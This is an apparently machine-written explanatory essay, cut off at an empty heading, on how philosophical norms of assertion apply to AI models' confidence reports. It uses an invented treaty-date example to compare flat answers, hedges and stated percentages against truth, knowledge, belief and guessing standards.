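# Epistemic norms of assertion and AI confidence reports

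## What a confidence report is and what a norm of assertion is

An assertion is the speech act of presenting something as true, such as stating that a shop is open. A norm of assertion is a rule for what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly, and philosophers of language have argued for about thirty years over what that rule is. Some hold that the claim must be true or that the speaker must know it, while others hold that it is enough to believe it or to have good grounds for believing it. The same question now arises for AI systems built on large language models, which generate text and which many people consult for facts. Such a system can give a bare answer, soften it with "probably" or attach a percentage, and the wording affects how heavily readers rely on the answer.

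Take an invented case. A user asks a language model in which year two states signed a minor treaty. Over 100 separate runs of the question, the model answers "1887" in 70. When the user asks how confident it is, it gives 90%. On past questions with this profile, meaning questions where its runs agreed about as often and it stated about the same confidence, its answers have been right 55% of the time. It could reply in any of these ways:

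- "1887."
- "Probably 1887."
- "I am 90% sure it was 1887."
- "My guess is 1887."
- "I don't know."

The bare "1887" is a flat answer, a declarative answer with no hedge and no confidence number. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to what they say. "My guess is 1887" offers the year with less commitment than an assertion, and "I don't know" makes no claim about the treaty. All five are confidence reports, which are any outputs that convey how sure an AI system is. Flat answers count because readers take an unqualified sentence as a sign of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) accordingly counted the absence of a hedge as a marker in its own right when testing how 13 models use such words.

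Hedges are imprecise. People use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, according to studies collected in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025). They also hedge out of politeness, as in "You might have misunderstood this paragraph". Percentages can be imprecise too, because speakers tend to round them, so "90%" often means "about 90%". Chatbots have not always used hedges or percentages much. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

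### Why the three numbers pull apart

The three numbers measure different things, and which of the five replies would be proper depends partly on which number a reply ought to match.

The 70 in 100 is the model's sampling agreement, the share of repeated runs in which it gives the same answer. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for the model's credence, a credence being a degree of confidence in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan compute it sentence by sentence. They draw *K* further responses to the same question, have a language model judge which of them contradict the sentence, and take

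confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting responses ÷ *K*).

If the 30 remaining runs in the treaty case all name other years, the answer "1887" scores 1 − 30/100 = 0.7. The calculation does not use the date on the treaty. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the method also does not carry over well to models that write out long chains of reasoning, where the steps depend on one another and their structure varies from run to run.

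The model generates the 90% as further text when asked for a number, while the 55% is a record of past success that someone has to obtain by checking answers against the facts.

Tests on real models show the same kind of divergence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. For each answer they collected the confidence the model stated alongside it, a rating the model gave the finished answer in a separate call, and the agreement with three further runs. DeepSeek was right on about 91% of the questions, yet its later ratings averaged 78%. To test how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer would score above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. Stated confidence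 scored 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement scored 0.765 and 0.790. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred in all three extra runs. With so few errors the estimates are rough, but the recurring ones show that a model can repeat a misconception as consistently as a fact. When the researchers held an answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent terms, the figure moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

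Stated confidence did far worse in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026). The main models in the study were right between 16% and 29% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence that the experimenters derived from the probabilities the models had assigned to their answers. The questions were hard for these models, which probably explains much of the difference from the trivia test. Still, stated confidence was a good guide to correctness in one setting and far too high in the other, so it would be rash to pick any one of the three numbers in advance as the model's real confidence. The 35-point gap between 90% and 55% in the treaty case is well within the range that experimenters have found.

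### Matching the speaker and matching the world

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish two aims a developer might have. Eliminating factual errors requires the model's output to match the external world, while expressing uncertainty faithfully requires it to match the model's internal state. Yona and colleagues think the second aim is more achievable because everything it depends on lies inside the system. The second aim sets a belief-relative standard, which compares what a speaker says with the speaker's own state. A world-relative standard compares what the speaker says with the facts or with long-run frequencies.

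Sincerity is belief-relative. A speaker is sincere when the state the speaker expresses is the state the speaker is in, and someone who sincerely asserts a falsehood is mistaken without being a liar. Calibration is world-relative. It is the match between stated confidence and the share of such statements that turn out true, so that for every level *q*,

P(the answer is correct | the stated confidence is *q*) = *q*.

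By this definition a forecaster who says "70%" on many occasions should be right on 70% of them.

A model can be calibrated and still give confidence reports that are uninformative or misleading about particular answers. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for telling good answers from bad. Overall calibration can also hide miscalibration on one kind of question. Suppose the treaty model had stated 90% confidence on 1,000 past questions, 100 of which had the treaty question's profile. If it had answered 55 of those 100 and 845 of the other 900 correctly, it would have been right on exactly 900 of the 1,000, and its 90% reports would be calibrated overall. A user who asked about the treaty would still get a number 35 points too high for questions of that kind.

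The two standards can recommend different replies to the same user. If sampling agreement is a fair measure of the model's state, then "I am 70% sure" is the sincere report, but it overstates the record by 15 points. "I am 55% sure" fits the record, but it matches neither the model's sampling agreement nor the number it states when asked. "I am 90% sure" meets neither standard, unless the number a model states is the best evidence of its state, in which case the report is sincere. Whether a language model has a state for its words to match, and whether it asserts anything when it answers, are both disputed.

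Terms in this area have no settled usage. Liu and Cohan use "faithful calibration" for a fit between a model's words and its internal confidence, so the notion is belief-relative despite its name. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks in its published constitution for them that Claude be "truthful", in the sense that it sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. It also asks that Claude be "calibrated", which includes both basing its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning and not conveying more or less confidence than it has. A model could convey exactly the confidence it has and still be badly calibrated in the statistical sense, if that confidence was misplaced.

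### What kind of rule a norm of assertion is

The philosopher Timothy Williamson started the current debate in 1996 by proposing that a single rule governs assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, an entry by Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili, gives the general form of such a rule as

One must: assert *p* only if *p* has C,

where *p* is a proposition and C is the property in dispute. The rule sets a condition on permission. A speaker whose claim lacks C may not assert it, but a speaker whose claim has C need not speak up, and may have other reasons to keep quiet.

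Williamson also held that the rule is constitutive, meaning that it makes assertion the act it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains the idea through his analogy with chess, whose rules make it the game it is. On this view, an utterance counts as an assertion because the rule applies to it, even if the speaker breaks the rule, so a lie is still an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* describes Pagin's doubts about the comparison. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules and can look them up when they do, whereas philosophers defend their candidate norms by appealing to intuition and to the oddity of certain remarks, and still disagree.

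In *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, Graham (2023) uses the more modest notion of a social norm, an expectation that members of a community share and enforce on one another with praise and blame. A social norm can differ from a constitutive rule. Professional basketball, for example, has rules against contact, but referees seldom enforce them and hold players to a more lenient standard. The social reading is easier to apply to AI systems, because users and developers can decide what to demand of a machine's answers without first settling what defines assertion.

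On either reading, the rule concerns the speaker's epistemic standing, meaning how well placed the speaker is with respect to the truth of the claim. Politeness, morality, law and prudence also bear on assertions, but they apply equally to questions, orders and wordless actions. These demands can conflict. Someone who betrays a friend's secret may satisfy every proposed norm of assertion and still act badly, while someone who lies to save a life acts well despite breaking a norm of assertion. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, notes that all parties to the debate accept this and consider it legitimate to break the norm when a life is at stake. The distinction is useful for AI systems too. A company might prefer the flat "1887" because users like decisive answers, but that preference doesn't settle whether the model's epistemic standing on 1887 is good enough for a flat answer.

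### Four candidates, and how philosophers test them

Four proposals for the property C dominate the literature:

- The truth norm: assert *p* only if *p* is true.
- The knowledge norm: assert *p* only if you know *p*.
- The belief norm: assert *p* only if you believe *p*.
- The reasonable-belief norm, also known as the justification norm: assert *p* only if it is reasonable for you to believe *p*.

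The truth norm and the knowledge norm are factive, so a false assertion always breaks them, since nobody can know what is false. The belief norm and the reasonable-belief norm are non-factive, so a speaker can meet them while asserting something false. Meeting the truth norm depends only on whether the claim is true, and meeting the belief norm depends only on whether the speaker believes it. The knowledge norm requires both truth and belief. The reasonable-belief norm depends on the quality of the speaker's grounds, which can be good even when the claim is false.

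Philosophers choose among these proposals by testing them against cases in which an assertion seems plainly right or plainly wrong. In lottery cases, a speaker tells a ticket-holder "Your ticket did not win" based only on the odds. Other cases use sentences of a type G. E. Moore made famous, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", which sound absurd although they could be true. Philosophers also cite the challenge "How do you know?", which listeners can put to almost any assertion, even if the speaker never mentioned knowledge. In another group of cases, a speaker has excellent grounds for a claim that happens to be false, and experimenters have polled the public about these.

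The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who has owned a cat for years and tells a friend, "I have a cat at home", unaware that burglars have just taken it. Under a factive norm this person has broken the rule, but hardly anyone would blame them. Keith DeRose, who defends a version of the knowledge norm, therefore distinguishes primary propriety, complying with the rule, from secondary propriety, having good reason to think one complies. The cat owner's remark has only secondary propriety. If the owner had instead said "I have no cat", intending to deceive, the burglary would have made the remark true. It would then have had primary propriety under the truth norm, but deserved no credit.

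The same separation applies to the treaty case. If the two states signed in 1888, the flat answer "1887" breaks a factive norm however the model arrived at it. A language model may not be open to blame in the ordinary sense, but we can still ask how reliable the process behind a false answer is. The process may get such questions right nearly always or only 55% of the time, and the weaker record is a reason to change how the model answers. Yona and colleagues call errors that a model makes while genuinely confident "honest mistakes". They hold that better reporting of uncertainty cannot remove these errors and that the model has to learn more facts.

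Critics regard the appeal to excuses as a way of protecting factive norms from counterexamples. They argue that if speakers avoid blame by reasonably believing that they satisfy the rule, then that is the standard people actually apply, and the norm should incorporate it. The dispute is hard to settle by collecting more reactions, because a person who hears about the burglary and says the owner did nothing wrong may mean that the owner kept the rule, or that the owner broke it and had an excuse.

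## Norms that require truth or knowledge

Williamson (1996) defended the knowledge norm by appealing to how people ordinarily talk. His evidence included Moore-type sentences, lottery cases, and the challenge "How do you know?", and he held that the knowledge norm, unlike the truth norm, explains the last two.

### Lottery tickets and "How do you know?"

In *Stick to the Facts*, Whiting sets out the lottery argument with an example. The organisers of a lottery have drawn the winning ticket but have not yet released the result. Stanley's ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Elliot, who knows only the odds, tells him flatly, "Your ticket didn't win." Elliot is almost certainly right, yet he seems in no position to say this, even if the ticket did lose. DeRose, in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries*, observes that weaker remarks such as "It's probably a loser" and even "It's all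 but certain that it's a loser" seem quite all right.

If Elliot's lottery had a billion tickets, his risk of error would be a thousand times smaller, but his unqualified remark that the ticket lost would sound just as wrong. So the problem can't be that the probability is too low. Williamson argues that Elliot doesn't know that the ticket lost, because nobody can know this from the odds alone. If speakers may assert only what they know, Elliot's remark breaks the rule however large the lottery is.

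The truth norm seems to permit Elliot's remark, since the ticket did lose. Its defenders might add that a speaker also needs evidence, and Williamson agrees that this rule would follow from the truth norm. He appeals to a general principle of responsibility: if we should do something only when a condition holds, we should do it only when we have evidence that the condition holds. We should not bury the living, for example, so we should bury people only when we have evidence that they are dead. Likewise, if we should assert only truths, we should assert only what our evidence supports. But Elliot satisfies this rule too, because his evidence makes his claim 99.9999% probable, so neither the truth norm nor the evidence rule explains what is wrong with his remark.

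The argument from challenges is simpler. Someone who says that a car is unsafe to drive can expect the question "How do you know?" A more aggressive listener asks "Do you know that?", and a still more aggressive one says "You don't know that!" The speaker cannot answer these challenges by saying they never claimed to know. If they reply "I think so" or "Probably", listeners take them to have backed away from the original claim. Under the knowledge norm, the listeners are questioning whether the speaker had the knowledge that the rule requires. The challenges look excessive under the truth norm, since a speaker who says something true has followed the rule, whether or not they can explain how they know it.

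The argument assumes that "How do you know?" is really a question about knowledge. Some critics think people use it only to ask for the speaker's reasons. Graham finds it telling that nobody adds "Yes, but how do you know?" after a speaker has given excellent reasons.

### Benton's recent defence

In *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, Benton gives the lottery argument less weight than Williamson did, because some people, including some who accept the knowledge norm, don't find Elliot's remark improper. He relies more on several conversational habits that the norm would explain together. People use "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" interchangeably to ask for the time. Someone who can't answer the first question says "I don't know", even though the question was about the meeting, not anyone's knowledge. The norm would also explain why "Perhaps Amia went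 home early, but I don't know that she did" is fine, while "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" is odd, since a speaker who knows has no need to hedge.

Benton also revives an argument from Jonathan Adler about how speakers build on one another's claims. One detective says that Miss Scarlett did the murder or the weapon was a wrench. Another replies that the wrench is too heavy for Miss Scarlett, so the two can't both be true. If the first detective had only been reporting a high probability, the reply would count against the claim. Suppose the probability that at least one of the two is true was 0.9, and the probability that both are true was 0.5. Once we rule out both being true, the probability of the original claim falls to

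(0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Yet nobody hears the reply as an objection. Both detectives treat the first claim as settled and use the second to narrow it. Benton takes this to support the knowledge norm over norms that require only rational credibility. Whiting points out that it supports the truth norm equally well.

Graham's main objection to Benton is that these habits may show only that speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, not that they are permitted to assert only what they know. As an example, Graham cites Peter van Elswyk's proposal that an unqualified sentence contains a silent "I know", so that "Whales are mammals" means roughly "Whales are mammals, I know". Grammar would then explain the habits without any norm. Graham doesn't defend the proposal, but argues that Benton has to show that the knowledge norm explains the evidence better. If van Elswyk is right,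 a model's unqualified answer of "1887" means roughly "1887, I know", and it can mislead the user even if no norm of assertion requires knowledge.

### The case for a truth norm

In *Must we know what we say?*, Weiner (2005) denies that speakers must always know what they assert. His main counterexamples are predictions. In one, Captain Jack Aubrey, who has long experience of fighting the French navy, watches enemy ships manoeuvre all day and tells his lieutenant that the French will wait until nightfall to attack. Aubrey doesn't know this, but his remark seems proper. Defenders of the knowledge norm can reply that predicting is a different speech act from asserting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benton and Turri have proposed a separate account of prediction.

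Weiner's alternative is a norm that assertions be true, combined with the conversational norms that govern every speech act. It is simpler in that the rule for assertion mentions only truth, and we need the conversational norms anyway to explain other kinds of talk. He draws these from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should, among other things, say no more than is needed and avoid ambiguity. Whiting reconstructs how they are supposed to explain the lottery case:

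1. Stanley already knows that his ticket almost certainly lost, so he gains nothing from a reminder of the odds.
2. Elliot's remark would therefore be worth making only if he had inside information, and Stanley will assume that he has some.
3. Elliot has none, so his remark is misleading even though it is true.

Weiner offers a further explanation for the case where Stanley doesn't know the odds. Listeners expect a speaker to have evidence, and the most likely evidence for "Your ticket didn't win" is news of the result. A speaker who knows only the odds should avoid the ambiguity by saying "almost certainly".

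Whiting accepts the truth norm but thinks this defence of it fails. Suppose Elliot has learned that the lottery balls are weighted against Stanley's number. His remark no longer misleads Stanley about whether he has inside information, yet he still shouldn't flatly say that the ticket lost. Speakers can also usually prevent a misleading suggestion by disowning it, as when someone writes in a reference that Jones has nice handwriting and adds that they don't mean to imply that he is a poor philosopher. But if Elliot has no inside information and says so, his remark sounds no better, so the misleading suggestion can't be the whole problem.

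Whiting's own defence distinguishes between there being a reason or permission and a person having it. Pip sees what looks like chocolate in a cupboard. It is toy food, but real chocolate happens to be hidden at the back. If Pip opens the cupboard, we wouldn't say that he did so because there was chocolate in it, even though he believed there was and he was right. Whiting concludes that people can act on a fact only if they know it. For assertion, this means that the truth of a claim permits anyone to assert it, but only those who know it can act on that permission. Someone who asks "How do you know?" is then asking whether the speaker has the permission or merely happens to be covered by it. Elliot does not know that the ticket lost, so he cannot act on the permission to say that it did.

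This explains the evidence, but it depends on Whiting's claim about knowledge and action, which he supports with examples but does not try to prove. It also makes the truth norm very similar to the knowledge norm in practice, because speakers who want to assert something because it is permitted must still wait until they know it.

### Unlucky speakers

The owner of the stolen cat illustrates what Turri, in *Objections and Replies*, calls probably the most popular and persistent objection to the knowledge norm. It applies equally to the truth norm. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) reports that Williamson accepts the consequence critics find implausible, that a speaker may have excellent evidence for an unwarranted assertion. Such a speaker breaks the rule but acts reasonably if their evidence makes it very probable that they know. This doesn't excuse Elliot, because his evidence makes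 it very probable that the ticket lost but not at all probable that he knows it did.

Benton also offers an explanation for why so many people deny that the unlucky speaker has broken a rule. He cites studies by Turri and Peter Blouw in which participants read about someone who broke a rule unintentionally. Nearly all of them agreed that the person was not to blame, but about half also denied that the person had broken the rule, although the story made it clear that they had. When asked whether the person had *unintentionally* broken the rule, participants agreed. Turri and Blouw call this mistaken denial excuse validation. People seem reluctant to say that a blameless person broke a rule because it sounds like an accusation.

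These results weaken the objection, but they do not establish that assertion has a factive norm. Participants in the studies could tell from the story what the rule was, whereas the rule for assertion is in dispute. Experiments on false assertions have given conflicting results.

### Whether assertion has a norm of its own

Some philosophers reject the assumption that assertion has its own norm. Herman Cappelen argues that "assertion" doesn't pick out a useful category of speech. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, accepts the category but denies that it has a special norm. He argues that assertions are actions, and that the norms on actions in general can explain what is wrong with bad assertions.

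Greenberg argues that a sincere speaker acts partly on a belief. If a tourist asks for the station and you say that it is round the corner, you say so partly because you believe it. People can criticise an action for the belief behind it as well as for its goal. When Theresa May called an early election in 2017 and lost her majority, critics could say that she didn't need a larger majority, or that she had too little evidence that she would win one. The second criticism relies on a general rule against acting on epistemically faulty beliefs. If "faulty" means "short of knowledge", Elliot's remark breaks the rule and "How do you know?" is a fair question. Those who prefer a truth or justification norm can define "faulty" accordingly. Greenberg doesn't choose between these definitions, so the dispute over the norm of assertion becomes a dispute over which beliefs people may act on.

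Greenberg thinks his account also handles lies better. Someone who tells a Nazi that no Jews are hiding under the floorboards doesn't know this, since it is false. The lie therefore has an epistemic fault under the knowledge norm, even if moral reasons outweigh it. Greenberg finds this implausible because he thinks that if anything is wrong with the lie, it is the deception. Brian Ball, who defends the knowledge norm, replies that lying is always wrong in some way, even when it is justified, and that the norm explains why.

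Other defenders look for cases where the standards for action and assertion differ. Jessica Brown describes Sally, who has checked a timetable and believes that the next train is an express. Sally would like to catch an express but can manage without one, so her evidence is good enough for boarding, but it seems too weak for telling a stranger who urgently needs an express that this is one. Greenberg replies that boarding the train and telling the stranger are separate actions with different amounts at stake, so a general norm on action can demand more evidence for telling the stranger.

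Benton replies that sceptics have to explain the evidence better and cannot merely suggest that other norms might do so. That is a fair complaint against a bare appeal to prudence or etiquette, but Greenberg does offer an explanation. His account is harder to apply to language models because it traces the fault in an assertion to the speaker's belief. If a model has no beliefs, criticism of its false answer has to fall on the people who released it, who acted on their own beliefs about its reliability.

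### Truthfulness as a standard for AI systems

A standard for outputs avoids that difficulty. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose holding AI systems to truthfulness instead of honesty. They define the terms as follows, where *S* is any statement:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states *S*, *S* is true.
- A system is honest if, whenever it states *S*, it believes *S*.
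- A system is undeluded if, whenever it believes *S*, *S* is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truth, because an honest system may believe falsehoods. In practice, Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

An evaluator can check whether a statement is truthful by comparing it with the facts, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the system believes. Evans and colleagues found it unclear what beliefs, if any, the language models of 2021 had, and this was one of their objections to relying on honesty alone. Their truthfulness standard ignores why a system made a statement and how a particular listener understood it, and it almost always allows the system to stay silent. The standard resembles the truth norm in content, but they recommend it as a rule for society to adopt, not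 as part of what assertion is.

Evans and colleagues revise the rule against falsehoods in two ways. Since evaluators often can't be sure what is false, the rule targets statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the context, and even a statement that is more likely true than false can be unacceptable if the system made it with far more confidence than it deserved. Since a system can't be expected to detect every error, the rule covers only cases in which an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem. A statement that meets both conditions is a negligent falsehood, even if it turns out to be true.

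Whether recognition was feasible depends on the information available to the system and on what AI systems of the time can do, not on the particular system's abilities, since companies could otherwise escape the rule by deploying weak systems. Evaluators might compare the statement with what similar systems say. For example, a sales system's claim that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light is negligent if the hat blocks only one band, UVB, and nearly all comparable systems would give a more accurate answer or say "I don't know". Alternatively, evaluators could score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and train benchmark systems to predict these scores. A statement would be negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark systems both scored it below a set threshold. The standard would rise as the benchmark systems improved.

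Evaluators could judge a whole system by averaging over many of its statements, but many half-truths might then outweigh a serious lie. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim's falsity as (1 − accuracy)<sup>*a*</sup>, where a larger *a* gives more weight to severe falsehoods. Two claims of accuracy 0.5 count as much as one obvious falsehood when *a* = 1, but it takes eight such claims when *a* = 3.

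The proposal needs evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the system they are judging. In 2021 Evans and colleagues wrote that human experts still outperformed AI on almost all questions, but they warned that this would change. Some later work instead uses a standard based on the speaker's beliefs. Anthropic's constitution uses "truthful" for what Evans and colleagues call honesty, and Yona and colleagues also favour a belief-relative aim because it is easier for developers to achieve. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, were mainly concerned with what outsiders can check.

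### The flat answer and the percentage

Suppose first that the states signed the treaty in 1887. The flat answer "1887" then satisfies the truth norm. It almost certainly breaks the knowledge norm, even if language models can know things, because a process that gets only 55% of such questions right is unlikely to be a source of knowledge. Elliot's evidence was far better and still wasn't enough. The answer also does badly under the evidence rule that Williamson derived from the truth norm, since a 55% record is weak support for any claim. However, it passes under the scoring method of Evans and colleagues. Evaluators who have found the treaty will score it close to 1, so it can't fall below the threshold on both scores. The method therefore allows a lucky guess, although a test of the whole system would reveal the 45% of similar answers that are wrong.

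If the treaty dates from 1888, the flat answer "1887" breaks both norms. The excuse for unlucky speakers does not apply, because the model's record does not make it very probable that it knew the year, and anyone who reran the question would have seen 30 runs in 100 disagree. Whether the answer is a negligent falsehood depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark systems score "1887" at 0.55, the answer is negligent with a threshold of 0.8 but not with a threshold of 0.5.

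A model that says "I am 90% sure the treaty dates from 1887" does not claim to know the year, so a rule against asserting "1887" without knowledge doesn't forbid the report. The treaty's date makes "1887" true or false, but it doesn't determine whether 90% is the right number. To apply a truth or knowledge norm to the report, we would first have to decide what it asserts. It might describe the model's own state or say how probable the date is. On the second reading, we would also need to know what makes such a claim true and whether anyone can know it.

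Evans and colleagues add a rule that a stated probability isn't negligent if it lies between the evaluators' probability and that of the benchmark systems. If the benchmark probability for 1887 is 55%, a report of 90% isn't negligent when the evaluators have established that the year was 1887, because 90% lies between 55% and 100%. If they have established that it was 1888, the range is 0% to 55%, so the rule doesn't cover the report. The same report, made on the same grounds, can therefore be judged differently depending on the date. Evans and colleagues treat calibration as a separate property for evaluators to test, since only clearly false probability estimates count as negligent falsehoods.

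## Norms that require only belief, and how guessing differs from asserting

The belief norm lets speakers assert whatever they believe, true or false. The owner of the stolen cat obeys it, because the owner believed the cat was at home, while a liar breaks it even if the lie happens to be true. The norm also explains why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" sounds absurd. If the second half is true, the speaker breaks the rule by asserting the first. But the norm seems to demand too little. Elliot may well believe that Stanley's ticket lost, and careless people believe many things on poor evidence, so the norm would let them assert these things.

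How much the norm demands depends on how confident a person must be to count as believing something. In *Assertion Is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that belief in the ordinary sense, what people report with "I think", takes little confidence, and that asserting takes no more. On their view, people may assert things that they don't know, aren't sure of, and sometimes consider less likely than not. They propose that speakers should give the question at hand the most specific answer they believe.

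### The evidence that assertion is weak

In one of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, Liam's friend John is bringing takeaway food to dinner. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food, 25% for Chinese, 15% for Thai and 5% for Italian. When Mark asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." The answer sounds ordinary, even though Liam's credence is only 0.55. In another example, an office lottery has 2,000 tickets, of which Claire holds 500 and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Lucy asks who is going to win, and Jill says, "It'll be Claire", although Claire's chance is only one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst acknowledge that some readers will object to Jill's remark, but point out that Liam's is enough to show that assertion is weaker than most philosophers have thought.

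Both examples are about the future, so a defender of the knowledge norm could set them aside as predictions. The example closest to the treaty question is about the past. A game-show contestant says they know only that the Seven Years' War began in the 1700s. The host insists on a guess, and the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." The year is wrong, but Mandelkern and Dorst think this is a perfectly good thing to say, even though everyone present knows that the contestant doesn't know.

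Mandelkern and Dorst also point to the way people elicit assertions. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get the answer "Joe will win", whereas "What are you certain of about the election?" would get only dull answers, such as that the election will take place. Similarly, if Liam says on the phone that John will bring Indian food, Mark can tell others that Liam thinks so, but saying that Liam is certain would overstate it. Listeners can ask Liam "Are you sure?" or "Do you know that?", but "Do you think that?" would be a strange response to what he just said. Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that an assertion already conveys belief and leaves open whether the speaker has anything stronger, such as certainty or knowledge.

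Mandelkern and Dorst argue that "Joe will win" is not short for "I think Joe will win". If it were, the speaker would be asserting something about their own opinion, and might well know it to be true. First, "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" is fine, but "Joe will win, but I don't know" is not, so "Joe will win" and "I think Joe will win" can't mean the same. Second, if someone asks what Mark thinks will happen, the reply "Joe will win" gives the speaker's own view, not Mark's. If speakers could silently drop "I think", they should be able to drop "Mark thinks" as well.

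### The lottery argument again

Williamson's lottery argument depends on the premise that it is improper to tell people flatly that they have lost when you know only the odds. Mandelkern and Dorst deny that this is always improper. Miriam has bought one ticket in a 2,000-ticket lottery and says she won't be saving for retirement this year. Lucy replies, "You're not going to win the lottery!" This seems reasonable, although Lucy has only the odds to go on. Miriam can protest, "You don't know that!", but she could say that about almost any claim. Someone who says that their car is parked around the corner can't rule out that it has been stolen, and few philosophers conclude that they should have said nothing. Lucy can also stand by her remark and tell Miriam not to cling to marginal possibilities.

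This doesn't fully account for Elliot's remark to Stanley. In Lucy's case the draw hasn't happened, so Miriam won't suspect her of having inside information, and the odds alone support her point about saving. In Elliot's case the organisers have already drawn the winner, and Stanley wants to know the result. Mandelkern and Dorst can explain the difference because they think standards vary with how much the people in a conversation care about avoiding error. A witness under oath should say only what they know, but a grocery clerk who directs a customer to the butternut squash needn't be certain which aisle it is in. On this view, asking "How do you know?" is a way of requesting a higher standard, and it would be silly to ask it of a contestant who has just admitted to guessing. But this flexibility makes the thesis hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that an assertion that seems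 to need knowledge belongs to a demanding context.

### What makes a guess good

If speakers may assert improbable things, we still need to explain why "It'll be Claire" is better than naming a colleague with one ticket. Mandelkern and Dorst explain this with a theory of guessing from their earlier paper, *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021). In the paper's example, Latif must choose between four law schools. Based on past applicants, he has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are natural guesses. "Not Yale" is odd, although it is more probable than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also odd, although it is more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%).

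Dorst and Mandelkern explain these reactions as a trade-off between being right and being informative. On their account a false guess is worth nothing, and the expected value of guessing *p* in answer to a question is

P(*p*) × *J*<sup>*Q*(*p*)</sup>,

where P(*p*) is the guesser's credence in *p* and *Q*(*p*) is the share of the possible answers that *p* rules out. *J* is a number from 1 upwards that measures how much the guesser values informativeness. When *J* is 1, precision adds nothing, and the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four schools. The best guess narrows to three schools once *J* passes 1.67, to "Yale or Harvard" at 2.80 and to "Yale" at 10.25. "Yale or Stanford" is never best, because "Yale or Harvard" rules out just as many schools and is more likely to be true.

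Now suppose that the treaty must date from one of 100 years, 1801 to 1900, and that the model has a credence of 0.70 in 1887 and 0.95 in the 1880s as a whole. "1887" rules out 99 of the 100 years and "the 1880s" rules out 90, so their expected values are 0.70 × *J*<sup>0.99</sup> and 0.95 × *J*<sup>0.90</sup>. The exact year is the better guess of the two when

*J*<sup>0.09</sup> > 0.95 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.357, which means *J* > 29.8.

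A guesser with *J* = 30 values a true exact year about 29 times as highly as a true answer that rules nothing out. That may be reasonable for a historian who needs the year for a footnote. Someone who wants only a rough idea of the period would have a much lower *J* and should get "the 1880s". The formula gives no credit for near misses, though. If the states signed in 1888, "1887" and "1807" both score zero. Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately leave closeness to the truth out of their model, but it often matters for dates and other quantities.

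Some support for the formula comes from a well-known mistake about probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% of participants chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Dorst and Mandelkern suggest that participants were ranking the options by their quality as guesses. If the chance that Linda is a feminist is 0.8 whether or not she is a bank teller, the longer description has the higher expected value whenever *J* exceeds 2.44. In a later experiment by Katya Tentori and Vincenzo Crupi, participants compared "Mark is a scientist" with "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery". More participants ranked the second as more probable when Mark held more tickets,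 as the formula predicts. If Dorst and Mandelkern are right, people who give a probability may partly be reporting how good their answer is.

The trade-off doesn't depend on this formula. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) also weigh credence against specificity in *Better permissible guesses*, but without using expected value.

A good guess also depends on how someone asks the question. If Latif's friends ask where he will go, "Yale" is a good guess, but if they ask whether he will go to Yale, "No" is the better guess. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) presents this as a conflict between the plausible demands that we guess the most likely answer and that our guesses fit together. It argues that a familiar appeal to context doesn't resolve the conflict. A chatbot that followed the first demand could confuse its users. If its credence in 1887 were 0.40, and lower for every other year, it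 would answer "1887" when asked for the date and "No" when asked whether the date was 1887.

### Whether guessing is a separate act

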